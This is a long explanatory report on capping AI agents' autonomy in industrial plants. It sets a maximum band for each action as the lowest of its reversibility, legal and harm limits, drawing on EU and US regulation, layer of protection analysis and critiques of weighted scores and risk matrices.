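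Actions are harder to undo when several agents work at once. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that undoing one agent's work may require coordination with the others if their actions have interleaved. For example, one agent moves the pump repair to Thursday, and a second plans a production run around the new date. If the first agent moves the repair back, the production plan no longer works, and someone has to undo that too.

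Some recent systems prepare their compensations automatically. According to *POLAR*, SagaLLM generates them while building the workflow and runs them in reverse order if something fails. Another system, STRATUS, keeps a stack of its actions, and an "undo agent" reverses them when a severity score shows that it should. Both approaches could save engineers a lot of work, but a language model can write faulty compensations as well as faulty plans. A severity score also has to cover the fault that occurred. On the pump, a score based on vibration alone would miss a loss of cooling.

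### Staged writes

Delaying an action is often easier than undoing it. In a staged write, the agent's change is held as a draft outside the official record. If the draft is wrong, someone deletes it and the record stays as it was. Safin and Balta describe staging as a way to make a hard-to-undo write reversible until someone promotes the draft. If the receiving system doesn't support separate steps for proposing and committing a change, the company has to build its own holding area, which slows the work down.

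Staging alone doesn't lower the band. An agent whose drafts go live on a timer is still at Act, although the company now controls how long the undo window lasts.

*Cordon* (2026) extends staging to whole tasks. It holds back all of a task's outside effects until it has validated them together, which can catch errors that don't show up in any single step. For example, an order for a new pump bearing and a request to scrap that pump might each look reasonable alone, but they conflict.

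The company can also save a copy of any record it controls before each change. *Parallax* (2026) describes a system that does this before an agent overwrites or deletes anything. A saved copy can't recall a sent email or reverse an outside supplier's response, so *Parallax* recommends human approval for irreversible actions that reach outside the system.

Mohammadi and colleagues compared several of these methods on a workflow that ended in an email. They interrupted the workflow in five ways, including a tool failure, a timeout and outdated information. In each case, the email should not have been sent. They tested each method 100 times with each type of interruption, for a total of 500 trials per method.

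| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation afterwards | 400 |
| Return to a checkpoint and try again | 200 |
| Hold the email until the whole task is ready | 0 |
| Hold irreversible actions, but with the email in the wrong class | 300 |

Compensation failed in four of the five situations because it can't unsend an email. The checkpoint method failed after tool failures and timeouts because repeating the step sent the email again. Holding the email worked every time and blocked none of the 500 emails that should have gone out. Two older database techniques also had no failures once the researchers set them up for email, so the benefit comes from holding the action back, not from anything unique to Atomix. The last row matters most for a rating exercise. The software worked as designed, but 60% of the bad emails went out because someone had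 put them in the wrong class.

Holding back an action doesn't help much when a tool fails partway through a job. In a separate test on simulated retail tasks, Mohammadi and colleagues gave each tool call a 30% chance of failing, a deliberately extreme rate. Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks cleanly, and returning to a checkpoint did almost as well, with 16. Most of the other methods completed at most 7%. Neither test involved industrial equipment.

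No such software can guarantee that a task ending in two irreversible actions will complete both or neither. The system has to carry out one first, and it can't undo that one if the second fails permanently. For example, if an agent tells a contractor to collect a pump and its instruction to the store to release the pump then fails, the contractor's lorry can be left waiting at the gate.

### Where simple ratings go wrong

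Actions that are reversible one at a time may not be reversible together. Suppose the agent can cut the cooling flow by 1%, which an operator can easily restore. If the agent does this every hour for a day, the flow falls to about 79% of its starting value (0.99²⁴), which might be too little for the vessel. A large batch of actions can also take longer to undo than the time available. If a buyer needs 5 minutes to cancel an order, cancelling 300 takes 25 hours, but the supplier ships after 24. Reviewers should therefore limit the total as well as each action, and rerun the test for the largest batch the agent could produce before anyone checks its work.

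Waghmare and Sufi allow a claim of exact restoration only if three conditions hold: the earlier state is on record in full, the person or agent responsible can restore it without help, and nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change. Suppliers can easily break the last condition by acting on an order before the company cancels it. If the agent orders a specially machined shaft, the supplier may start cutting the steel within an hour, and after that the order can't be undone, even if the website offers free cancellation.

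Undoing a change can also remove work that colleagues have done since. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and a person later edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's error, but it also deleted the person's work in all four versions of the test. A method that merged the changes kept the person's paragraph. When both edits were on the same line, it stopped and left a person to resolve the conflict. Likewise, restoring Monday's version of a maintenance schedule on Wednesday removes the agent's mistake along with everything the planners did on Tuesday.

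Untested undo commands are another weakness. Waghmare and Sufi tried to undo an agent's change in Git, a program that keeps successive versions of files, after a colleague had made a later change. The standard command removed the colleague's change from the current version and kept the agent's. They also closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text. Reopening the tabs restored plain text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a formatted editor disappeared in all three. These small artificial examples don't measure how often undo fails in practice, but they show that a menu item labelled "undo" is poor evidence that an action can be reversed. A plant should make the change on a test system, have someone else make further changes, and then try to reverse the first one.

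If the fitter throws away the old bearing, the evidence needed to check the agent's diagnosis is lost, and any error may be repeated in ten other work orders. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep information between tasks, recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. If a vibration sensor is found to be faulty, engineers can then list the work orders that relied on it. However, only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer any way to roll back an action.

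Suppliers' labels are not a reliable shortcut either. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets suppliers mark a tool as read-only or destructive. It has no label for an action that the company can compensate for but not reverse. When Waghmare and Sufi converted these labels into their own classes, the results differed from their draft ratings for 118 of 481 tools. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) lists eight ways a workflow's outside effects can go wrong and the features a tool would need to prevent each one. The standard labels could not fully express any of those features.

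Human ratings vary too. Sufi reviewed a selection of 150 tools from the draft ratings and settled on a class for 148 of them. Only 75 matched the draft, while 67 were higher and six were lower. An AI model had proposed most of the reviewer's ratings, so this doesn't measure agreement between independent people. The reasons for the differences included whether outsiders might have seen a change and who could carry out the recovery. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025), three researchers scored ten agent applications by reading their code. Their agreement was 0.64 overall on a version of kappa for several raters, but only 0.30 on what actions the applications could take.

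Reviewers can reduce this variation by writing down the numbers behind each rating. A disagreement between "reversible" and "irreversible" is hard to resolve from the labels alone, but if the reviewers can see that one assumed a 24-hour window for undoing the action and the other a one-hour window, they can phone the supplier to check.

### How often agents take irreversible actions

The largest measurement comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from customers who use its Claude models in their own software, and had Claude classify each call from its context. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, such as those sending an email to a customer.

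That is still about 8,000 calls. The percentage is weak evidence about industrial plants, because software engineering accounted for nearly half the sample and programmers can usually go back to an earlier version of their code. The data come from one provider in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude could see only the context of each call, so it could not reliably distinguish real actions from tests or find out what happened later in the customer's systems. One group of calls concerned moving metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories, but Anthropic could not rule out that these actions were simulated.

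The figure is much higher in Waghmare and Sufi's draft ratings, which list 115 of 536 tools (21%) as irreversible. The two figures are compatible because theirs counts the tools an agent could use, while the other counts the calls it makes, and an agent may read a hundred files for every email it sends.

This is also why the share of calls that are irreversible can be misleadingly low. If an agent makes 99 harmless calls to prepare each purchase and then one that commits the company to pay, only 1% of its calls are irreversible, but every job ends with one. Anthropic examined calls individually and could not link them into jobs. A plant can link them using its own logs, and should count how many finished jobs include at least one action that it could not have undone in time.

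## Finding what law and regulators allow

The law may require a person to take or approve an action even if it is easy to undo. For example, a drug company could restore the previous version of a product specification in seconds, but US rules make its quality unit responsible for approving the new one. Reviewers therefore have to find the rules that cover each action on their list and work out the highest band those rules allow. This takes interpretation, because the rules don't use the four bands and many weren't written with agents in mind.

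### How to read a rule

Reviewers can ask five questions about any rule:

- Does it bind anyone yet? A draft doesn't, and neither does a law whose start date is still in the future.
- Whom does it bind? Many AI rules apply to the supplier of a system, and only some apply to the company that uses it.
- Which function does it cover? A rule about safety functions may have no effect on purchasing.
- Which techniques does it cover? A rule may exclude LLMs and allow simpler models.
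- What does a person have to do?

The answer to the last question usually determines the band. If a person must be able to stop the agent, the agent can go ahead while the person watches. If a person must approve an action, the agent has to wait. If a person must make the decision, the agent can offer options but can't choose one and ask the person to approve it.

| Kind of rule | What it demands | Highest band it leaves open |
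|---|---|---|
| Ban on a technique | Nobody uses this kind of model for this function | None for that function |
| Duty of human oversight | A person can monitor the system and step in | Act, if the person can step in before harm occurs |
| Duty of a named person | That person approves or signs | Decide |
| Duty of a named person | That person makes the decision | Recommend |
| Guidance without legal force | Nothing that the law will enforce by itself | Act, unless the company adopts the guidance as its own rule |

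No regulator has endorsed this translation, and a lawyer should check the result for any action that matters. When a rule could mean either "approve" or "decide", the company should use Recommend until the regulator clarifies it.

Some rules affect an agent without limiting its band. A statutory inspection interval, for instance, restricts the dates a maintenance agent may choose, so it belongs in the agent's fixed limits. Record-keeping duties can have a larger effect. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that a regulator may require a robust audit trail of AI-driven decisions, and that one can be hard to produce. A company that can't produce one would have to leave those decisions to a person.

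### Bans on a technique

Companies that make medicines for the EU must follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), rules for keeping products safe and consistent. In July 2025 European regulators published a draft annex on AI to the GMP guide, written with PIC/S, an international network of medicines inspectorates. The draft, *Annex 22*, covers AI models in critical applications, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

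Drapeau (2026) explains in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, an opinion article in the trade press, that the draft would let a company use a model in a critical application only if the model's parameters are frozen and it always gives the same output for the same input. Generative AI and LLMs "should not be used in critical GMP applications".

Suppose the vessel that the pump cools is used to make a medicine. An LLM agent could not set the temperature, because it directly affects the product. Lowering the agent from Act to Recommend wouldn't make it acceptable, because the draft's rules for critical applications also cover models that only provide input to an operator's decision.

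An LLM has no band for this job, but a frozen, predictable model could help control the temperature if it performed at least as well as the process it replaced and reported "undecided" when its confidence was low. The draft may require a person to review every output, depending on how critical the process is and how thoroughly the company has tested the model. It therefore seems to leave Act open to a well-tested model of this kind.

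The LLM agent could still book the fitter, assuming this has no direct effect on the product. For non-critical work, the draft makes qualified staff responsible for confirming that an LLM's output is suitable. If that means checking each booking, the highest autonomy level allowed is Decide.

Drapeau notes that the draft never uses the word "agent", so a company has to classify an agent by the models inside it. The company could use a frozen model to predict the temperature and an LLM to handle the paperwork. But if the LLM can override the predictions or choose which ones the operator sees, it influences a critical decision and the ban should cover it.

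The ban is still a proposal, and regulators may soften it. In *Good manufacturing practice*, a notice about a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) reports that responses to its 2025 consultation suggested support for allowing generative AI in medicine manufacturing. EMA asked experts at the workshop what safeguards could make this acceptable, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of safeguards and oversight would be enough.

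Drapeau reports that there was still no final text on 11 August 2026, and that the inspectors' working group planned to send one to the European Commission in the last quarter of the year. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting in June, give early 2027 as the planned publication date. Until the text is published, a manufacturer would be unwise to build an LLM into a critical step, because it might have to remove the model within months.

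The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and contains a narrower restriction. Manufacturers may use safety functions with "self-evolving" behaviour that comes from machine learning, but an independent body must assess them first. The manufacturer also sets the limits of each safety function in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change the settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.

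For example, a metal press might have a light curtain that stops it when a hand comes too close. This rule would let an agent adjust the press's ordinary working speed at Act, as long as the machine stays within its defined task and people can correct it at any time. The agent could not reduce the distance at which the curtain stops the press if a hand might then reach the moving parts. No band permits that change, because a supervisor's approval wouldn't make it lawful.

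The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so there is some doubt about whether the term covers models that learn during development and are then frozen. The regulation mainly binds manufacturers, but a plant that substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties. Connecting an agent to the press could count as a substantial modification if it created a new hazard that called for new protective measures. The plant should settle this with the press's manufacturer before connecting anything.

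### Duties of human oversight

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. One route into this class is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard counts six uses under critical infrastructure, all of them safety components, covering digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A water company has to consider this part of the list, but a mine or a chemical plant usually doesn't.

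The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the meaning of "safety component" in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Under the recitals, which explain the law's aims, systems that serve only purposes such as automation, convenience or performance optimisation do not have a safety function.

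That exclusion depends on a system's purpose, so a system can still be high-risk because of the consequences of its failure. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a German law firm's account of the Commission's interpretation, points out that this failure route can include systems that seem to have nothing to do with safety. For example, a water company might use an agent to schedule pump repairs more efficiently. If the agent postponed work on the pump that doses disinfectant, people could fall ill, so the company can't rule out the high-risk class just by calling the agent a scheduling tool. The European Commission has published draft guidelines with examples, but the examples aren't meant to cover every case.

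The class can also include actions that look harmless. Annex III lists systems that allocate work according to people's individual behaviour or personal traits. An agent that ranks fitters by how quickly they finished past jobs could fit this description, while one that books whichever fitter is free probably would not.

A low band can sometimes keep an agent out of the high-risk class. The Act exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work for a person's assessment. The supplier has to document why the exemption applies. Labelling the agent "Recommend" would not be enough if staff always followed its advice.

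None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The Omnibus moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It is unclear whether replacing an agent's LLM with a newer one would count as a significant change, so a company that buys early shouldn't rely on the exemption lasting. Companies must already support AI literacy among staff who use AI, whatever band the agent is in.

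Once the high-risk duties start, an agent at Act can meet the oversight requirements in Articles 14 and 26. Article 14 requires effective oversight, not approval of each action, so the duties are not a reason to put every action at Decide. The supplier must design the system so that people can understand its limits, monitor it, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. These measures must suit the system's risks, context and level of autonomy. Under Article 26, the company that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

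The Act requires prior confirmation in one area, the remote identification of people from biometric data such as their faces. With some exceptions, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act has no equivalent requirement for water pumps, so regulation does not always lower the band, at least under this law.

The oversight requirement can still rule out Act when people have too little time to step in. If the water company's agent slows a pump too much, customers might lose pressure after 4 minutes, while an operator needs 5 to notice and restore the flow. That would be hard to call effective oversight, even though Article 14 doesn't mention an undo window. The company would need a faster safeguard or a lower band.

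Requiring approval can also make oversight worse. An overloaded planner at Decide has no time to look for a pattern of errors, but one watching a well-limited agent at Act might have time. Article 14 requires the design to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

The European Union's Omnibus took machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk regime and told the Commission to add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. The explanatory page *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* describes this as relocating the protection. That is largely true for manufacturers, since the Commission must carry over the technical requirements, including Article 14 on human oversight. It does not have to carry over Article 26, so a factory may not get the same explicit duty to appoint competent overseers. In the meantime,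 the French occupational-safety body EUROGIP notes that the approach of the Machinery Regulation's existing health and safety requirements still applies in full.

### Duties to decide or sign

The US rule on drug specifications makes the manufacturer's quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting them. An agent can write and submit a specification, but the specification can't take effect until the unit approves it, so the maximum band is Decide.

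Drapeau describes a warning letter that the US Food and Drug Administration sent to a manufacturer in April 2026, with a separate section on inappropriate use of AI. The manufacturer had used AI-generated specifications and master production records without adequate review by its quality unit. On this account, the breach was in the review. The case therefore shows that a person's approval is not enough to comply if that person doesn't examine the work, but it doesn't show that agents are barred from drafting such documents.

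Other duties require a person to do more than approve. EU law requires a Qualified Person, an expert whom the manufacturer appoints, to certify each batch of medicine before it goes on sale. An agent could collect the test results and list any deviations from the recipe. If it also concludes that the batch is fit for sale and the Qualified Person merely signs, the company may struggle to show that the person made the judgement. Recommend is the safer maximum level here. The same concern applies to certifications on regulatory filings.

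Reviewers should also check who can apply the signature. An agent with access to a stored electronic signature can complete the action alone, so it is at the Act level regardless of whose name appears on the certificate.

### Guidance without legal force

The most directly relevant text for agents in OT is the non-binding guidance that CISA, ASD's ACSC and seven partner agencies published in December 2025. The agencies write that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT environments, because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and LLMs can produce plausible but false information.

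The agencies use "safety" to mean preventing physical systems from harming people or property. By that definition, deciding whether to keep the reactor vessel running while its only cooling pump vibrates is a safety decision. At Decide, the LLM would choose and a person would release its choice, which is too close to what the agencies warn against. A company that follows the guidance should therefore stop at Recommend.

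Even at Recommend, false information can mislead the person who decides. The agencies suggest training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as a separate vibration or temperature sensor or their own senses. If the shift engineer can't do this, Observe may be a better maximum, although a false flag could still mislead them.

The guidance is less strict about control in general. It advises operators to limit AI's active control of OT without a "human in the loop", both for safety and because AI may respond too slowly for the process. The agencies use this phrase more broadly than its frequent meaning of a person approving every action. For systems that only advise, they propose sending recommendations through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. For AI that updates control logic, they propose using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to trigger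 human intervention. Between those interventions, the AI runs without approval, which is Act. The guidance therefore restricts Act in OT but does not exclude it.

It also calls for a way to return any process that uses AI to conventional automation or manual work. The company should decide in advance how poor the AI's performance has to be before the plant switches back. Manual work requires people who can still do it, and the agencies warn that staff may lose these skills if they rely heavily on AI.

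None of this binds a company unless a contract, licence or other rule incorporates it. A company that departs from it should still write down why, because an inspector or insurer may ask about it after an accident.

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (Lee and White, 2024), a paper from the nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, states that it represents neither requirements nor guidance. It sorts AI systems by how much a failure would matter and how much autonomy the system has. For autonomy, it refers to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's levels and puts them in two groups, the first containing insight and collaboration and the second containing operation and full autonomy. Scrutiny may increase with the significance of failure, and greater autonomy can leave people less time to respond.

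The combination of the two matters most when a failure could seriously affect safety. If people can verify the output before anyone uses it, as with an AI that helps design a safety system, the regulators want a robust verification process. If nobody can verify it in time, either the AI has to work properly or a more robust system has to limit the harm when it fails. The regulators warn that any use of AI may be very hard to justify where the consequences are highest. Neither the paper nor the NRC's levels set a maximum band. An operator still has to satisfy its own regulator, and approval in one of the three countries doesn't guarantee approval in the others.

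One of the paper's examples shows how a modest maintenance task can affect reactor safety. An AI system analyses turbine maintenance records and identifies work that the plant could skip. With less maintenance, the turbine shuts down unexpectedly more often. Each shutdown can force the reactor to shut down too, which puts extra demands on its safety systems. A reviewer who looked only at the turbine would miss this risk to the reactor. The same agent could reasonably have a higher band for adding inspections than for removing them.

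The paper also gives an example that supports more autonomy. Workers sometimes handle radioactive material through gloves fixed into a sealed box. If an AI system could do the job, the risk that it damages the box might be negligible compared with the reduction in the workers' radiation dose. Keeping a person closer to the task would then make the work more dangerous, so even a cautious regulator could have reason to accept a higher band.

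### When several rules cover one action

The strictest binding rule sets the legal maximum, and the company may choose a lower one. Reviewers should record the two separately. Suppose the water company lets an LLM agent change pump speeds to save electricity. If the agent counts as a safety component, Article 14 will apply from December 2027 and will still allow the Act level, provided that an operator can intervene in time. After reading the joint OT guidance, the company might still choose the lower Decide level. If the form lists only "maximum: Decide", a later manager can't tell whether the company is free to raise it.

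The form should also name the rule, its status and the date of the next check. In 2025, for example, a pharmaceutical plant would have listed Annex 22 as a draft and set a date to look for the final version, because the text could still change and, once in effect, could ban a system the plant was already running.

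## Rating harm and fixing the maximum band

An action's maximum band is the lowest of three limits, which come from reversibility, the law and the harm a mistake could do. To set the harm limit, reviewers estimate how bad the mistake would be, how often the agent would make it and what else in the plant would stop it from hurting anyone.

### Severity, error rate and number of actions

Reviewers start with the worst credible result of a wrong action, assuming that nobody notices in time. They then estimate how often it could happen:

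harmful errors a year = actions a year × chance that an action is harmfully wrong

In *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, Chambers (2020), of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, gives an example from a fuel depot, using illustrative figures. An operator opens valves to send petrol from a ship to a storage tank, and picks the wrong tank once in 200 transfers. With 50 transfers a year, that is 0.25 errors a year, or a possible overflow every four years if nothing else prevents it.

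An agent can be far more accurate than that operator and still make dangerous errors more often. Suppose an agent makes one dangerous error in 10,000 actions, a rate 50 times lower than the operator's. If it takes 10,000 actions a year, it makes one dangerous error a year on average, four times as many as the operator.

The number of actions matters more for an agent than for a human operator because so little limits how often an agent acts. An operator with other work to do might adjust a reactor's temperature twice a day, while an agent can adjust it every hour of the year with almost no extra effort.

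An agent's errors also tend to cluster. If a faulty sensor leads it to make a wrong change, it will probably make the same change again an hour later, while the next shift's operator might get suspicious and check. Lee and White raise a similar concern about AI systems that several reactor sites share, since one cause could make all of them fail. An average of one error a year could therefore mean ten errors in one night every ten years. If ten errors together would do more harm than ten apart, reviewers should rate the harm from all ten happening in one night.

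Reviewers should write their estimates as numbers, even rough ones. *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, which reports randomised studies, notes that intelligence analysts have taken "serious possibility" to mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. It also notes that a number can make a rough guess look precise, so a range often shows the uncertainty better than a single figure.

The company then compares the estimate with the most it will accept. The targets below are invented, and a real company would set its own.

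| Worst credible result | Most the company accepts |
|---|---|
| A fitter wastes an afternoon | 20 times a year |
| The plant loses a batch | Once in 10 years |
| An explosion that could kill someone | Once in 10,000 years |

The harm limit is the highest band at which the estimate stays within the target. If an agent books fitters 2,000 times a year and gets one booking in 200 wrong, it wastes 10 afternoons. That is within the target, so the harm limit allows bookings at Act.

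### Counting the protective layers

A plant with a dangerous process has several defences, and an agent's mistake has to get past all of them to cause an explosion. Engineers use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to estimate how often that would happen. Dow and other chemical companies developed the method in the 1990s with the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body. In Britain it became the recommended method for fuel depots after the Buncefield explosion of December 2005, when petrol overflowed from a tank and the vapour caught fire.

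The analysis has four steps:

1. Choose one hazardous event, such as an explosion in the reactor.
2. List everything that could start it, and estimate how often each cause occurs.
3. Multiply each figure by the chance that each independent protective layer fails when the plant needs it.
4. Add up the results and compare the total with the target.

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 changes a year to a reactor's temperature setting, and one change in 10,000 is dangerous. That gives one demand a year on the protective layers. The only layer is a safety instrumented system that fails 1 time in 100:

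10,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/100 = 0.01 explosions a year

The target is 0.0001 a year, so the risk is 100 times too high. The plant's own records would be unlikely to reveal this, because for decades they would probably show only that the safety system shut the reactor down correctly about once a year.

### What an ordinary control system can count for

The obvious remedies are a better agent, fewer changes or an extra layer of protection. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, limits the credit a plant can claim for the first two and for some extra layers. It distinguishes safety systems that meet the standard from the control system that runs the plant day to day.

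According to Chambers, a plant can't claim that its ordinary control system causes fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, or about 0.09 a year. The plant shouldn't claim a lower rate for an agent that changes settings through that system, since engineers know less about how the agent fails. Suppose the company cuts the agent's changes to 900 a year, which reduces the demands to 0.09 a year. The estimate falls to 0.0009 explosions a year, still nine times the target. Because 0.09 is the lowest rate the company can claim, buying a more accurate model would not lower the estimate further.

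It could add a limit in the ordinary controller to reject dangerous temperatures. Ed Marszal of the safety consultancy Kenexis, who sits on a committee that helps develop the standard, explains the rules in a 2025 podcast. A plant can claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk for such a layer, which brings the estimate to 0.00009. It can claim only one such layer if the control system also started the event, and two if something else did, such as a pump failure. Because the agent works through the control system, the cautious reading is that the event starts there. The plant could then claim no further reduction for an alarm on the same system.

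The layer must also be separate from whatever caused the problem. If the agent can change the temperature limit, or if the limit relies on the same faulty sensor that misled the agent, the plant can't claim the tenfold reduction.

The target of 0.0001 a year covers explosions from every cause, so the agent's 0.00009 must be added to the risk from other causes. Chambers warns that analysts who assess one cause at a time can underestimate how much protection they need. If valve failures and operator errors already contribute 0.00005 a year, the agent brings the total to 0.00014, which exceeds the target, so harm rules out Act.

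Decide might still be acceptable. If the reviewer who releases each change catches nine in ten dangerous ones, the agent's share drops to 0.000009 and the total to 0.000059. The plant would need evidence for that catch rate, and the reviewer would need time and something to check against, such as a separate temperature gauge. At 900 changes a year, the reviewer would get two or three a day, compared with 27 a day at the original rate. Without the separate gauge, the harm limit is Recommend.

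### Why an agent should earn no credit as a layer

The company shouldn't include the safety benefit of an agent spotting trouble early in the calculation, although vendors can reasonably argue that this also makes a plant safer. Marszal's conditions for a protective layer include independence from the cause, regular testing, security against tampering and control over any changes to it.

An LLM agent does badly on most of these. It often reads the same sensors as the controller, and it may have caused the problem itself. It can respond differently to the same input, so a test it passed in March is weak evidence of how it will behave in June. The supplier may also have replaced the model since the test.

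A second agent that checks the first doesn't solve this if both run on the same model, because they are likely to misread a situation in the same way. Under the standard, even a standby backup controller doesn't count as independent of the main one, because they share parts such as firmware.

A small, frozen model with a single job might one day meet the conditions. A plant that can show its model meets them should still claim no more than the tenfold reduction that applies to ordinary control systems.

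An agent that gets no credit in a LOPA can still be useful. LOPA worksheets often have a separate line for safeguards that don't count as independent layers, and the plant can record the agent's early warnings there. The plant gets any benefit from the warnings but doesn't remove a relief valve because of them. Lee and White suggest that the effective way to manage AI failures in many applications may be to install the simplest possible technology alongside the AI.

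### The lowest limit decides

Each action now has three limits. With the bands in the order Observe, Recommend, Decide, Act:

maximum band = lowest of (harm limit, legal limit, reversibility limit)

| Action | Harm | Law | Reversibility | Maximum band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book a fitter | Act | Act | Act | Act |
| Change the reactor's temperature setting, with a separate gauge for the reviewer | Decide | Act | Decide | Decide |
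| Correct a drug specification in the US | Act | Decide | Act | Decide |
| Order a specially machined shaft | Act | Act | Decide | Decide |

A ban on a technique counts as a limit below Observe.

The table also shows which limit keeps an action out of a higher band. A more accurate agent would not raise the band for the drug specification, because the law sets the maximum. If the supplier accepted cancellations for a week, the shaft order could move up to Act.

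Taking the lowest limit also avoids counting the same problem twice. Harm and reversibility overlap, since a mistake that nobody can undo usually does more damage. Reviewers would count that overlap twice if they added the two together.

Under this rule, one overcautious rating is enough to keep an action in a low band, however good the case for automating it. Reviewers can reduce this problem by comparing the agent with the way people do the job now. As with the sealed box for radioactive material, the estimate should include any danger to the people who would otherwise do the work.

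Some companies use a simpler test. Honeywell, which sells industrial control systems, would let agents handle well-defined, repeatable tasks within set engineering limits and leave ambiguous or safety-critical decisions to people, according to TeckNexus' *Where Industrial AI Agents Should Be Allowed to Act Alone*. TeckNexus treats ambiguity as the deciding factor. A task's ambiguity is a good guide to how often an agent will make errors, but it doesn't help much in estimating how severe they would be. For example, Honeywell's list of early uses includes routine start-up sequences, which follow a fixed procedure but can be among a reactor's more dangerous operations. A plant would still need the harm estimate before letting an agent run one.

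### Why a weighted score can go wrong

A common alternative is to combine everything into one number. Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, describe a framework that rates each action from 0 to 1 on several dimensions, such as privacy, fairness and human oversight. Each dimension has a weight. In the simplest case, where each dimension has one rating, the score is:

score = 100 × sum of (weight × rating) / sum of weights

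Under the sample thresholds, an action that scores below 30 goes ahead automatically. From 30 to 60, the system applies safeguards that depend on the risk, and from 60 upwards it refers the action to a person.

Suppose an agent wants to correct a drug specification in the US, where the manufacturer's quality unit has to approve the change. Reviewers rate the legal problem at 1, the maximum. They rate harm, reversibility, privacy and cost at 0.1 each, and give all five dimensions equal weight:

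100 × (1 + 4 × 0.1) / 5 = 28

The agent can go ahead without approval, even though that is illegal, because the four mild ratings pull the average down. Adding five more dimensions rated 0.1 lowers the score further, to 19, although the action hasn't changed.

The company could give the legal dimension more weight, but it would need five times the weight of each other dimension to bring the score up to 60. With nine other dimensions, it would need more than 11 times the weight of each, so the company would have to recalculate the weight whenever the list of dimensions changed.

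AURA has two features that should catch this case. It measures how unevenly the risk is spread, on a scale from 0 to 100, and recommends a targeted review when the average is low but one rating dominates. The specification scores 72 on that scale. AURA also allows fixed rules, which usually override its other responses, and one of the paper's examples escalates any action with a medium legal risk. A careful user would therefore stop the agent, but that decision would come from the rule, and the average would have added nothing. It is simpler to apply the legal limit first.

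Scores are still useful for ranking actions within a band. If a company has 200 actions at Decide, all of them need a release, and it can use scores to judge which need the most careful one. Colleagues can debate the weights because they are written down. Scores can also change with circumstances. In the paper's example, a web agent is about to submit personal data on an untrusted site, and because the action scores 58, the agent stops to confirm the user's identity and email address. A plant could similarly use scores to add checks below the maximum band, as long as a low score never raises the maximum.

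### The trouble with risk matrices

Many companies already rate harm with a risk matrix, a table with likelihood on one side, severity on the other and a rating such as low, medium or high in each cell. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) quotes an international standard on risk assessment that describes matrices as fairly easy to use and able to give a quick ranking. Both qualities help when a team has to sort several hundred actions.

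The best-known critique is by Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*. He identifies four faults:

- A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%.
- It can give a smaller risk the higher rating.
- Its categories are a poor basis for deciding where to spend money on reducing risk.
- Different users can give the same risk opposite ratings, because the categories depend on judgement.

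The second fault is worst when frequent problems are mild and severe ones are rare. Suppose likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, anything above 0.5 counts as high, and the two always add up to 0.75. A risk with likelihood 0.65 and severity 0.1 has one high rating, so it is medium on the matrix. A risk with likelihood 0.4 and severity 0.35 has none, so it is low. Multiplying likelihood by severity gives 0.065 for the "medium" risk and 0.14 for the "low" one, so a company that followed the matrix would deal with the smaller risk first.

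Agents in a plant are likely to show this pattern, making many small scheduling errors and very few dangerous ones. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Vatanpour and colleagues tested the problem on 12 infections that patients can catch from blood transfusions, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. Severity and frequency were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81). Even so, the matrix ranked the real infections correctly by category, and wrong rankings appeared only when the researchers added invented infections that fitted the same pattern. However, the "low" category contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. The researchers concluded that a matrix should inform decisions but not determine them.

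For agents, one limitation of risk matrices noted in the international standard may matter more than any of Cox's four. A matrix cannot add risks up, so nobody can say how many low risks make a medium one. Reviewers who rate a single temperature change as "low" still know very little about the combined risk of 10,000 of them. A matrix is good enough for finding the actions that need a proper estimate, but reviewers should do the multiplication before they allow Act.

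### How ExxonMobil limits two of its agents

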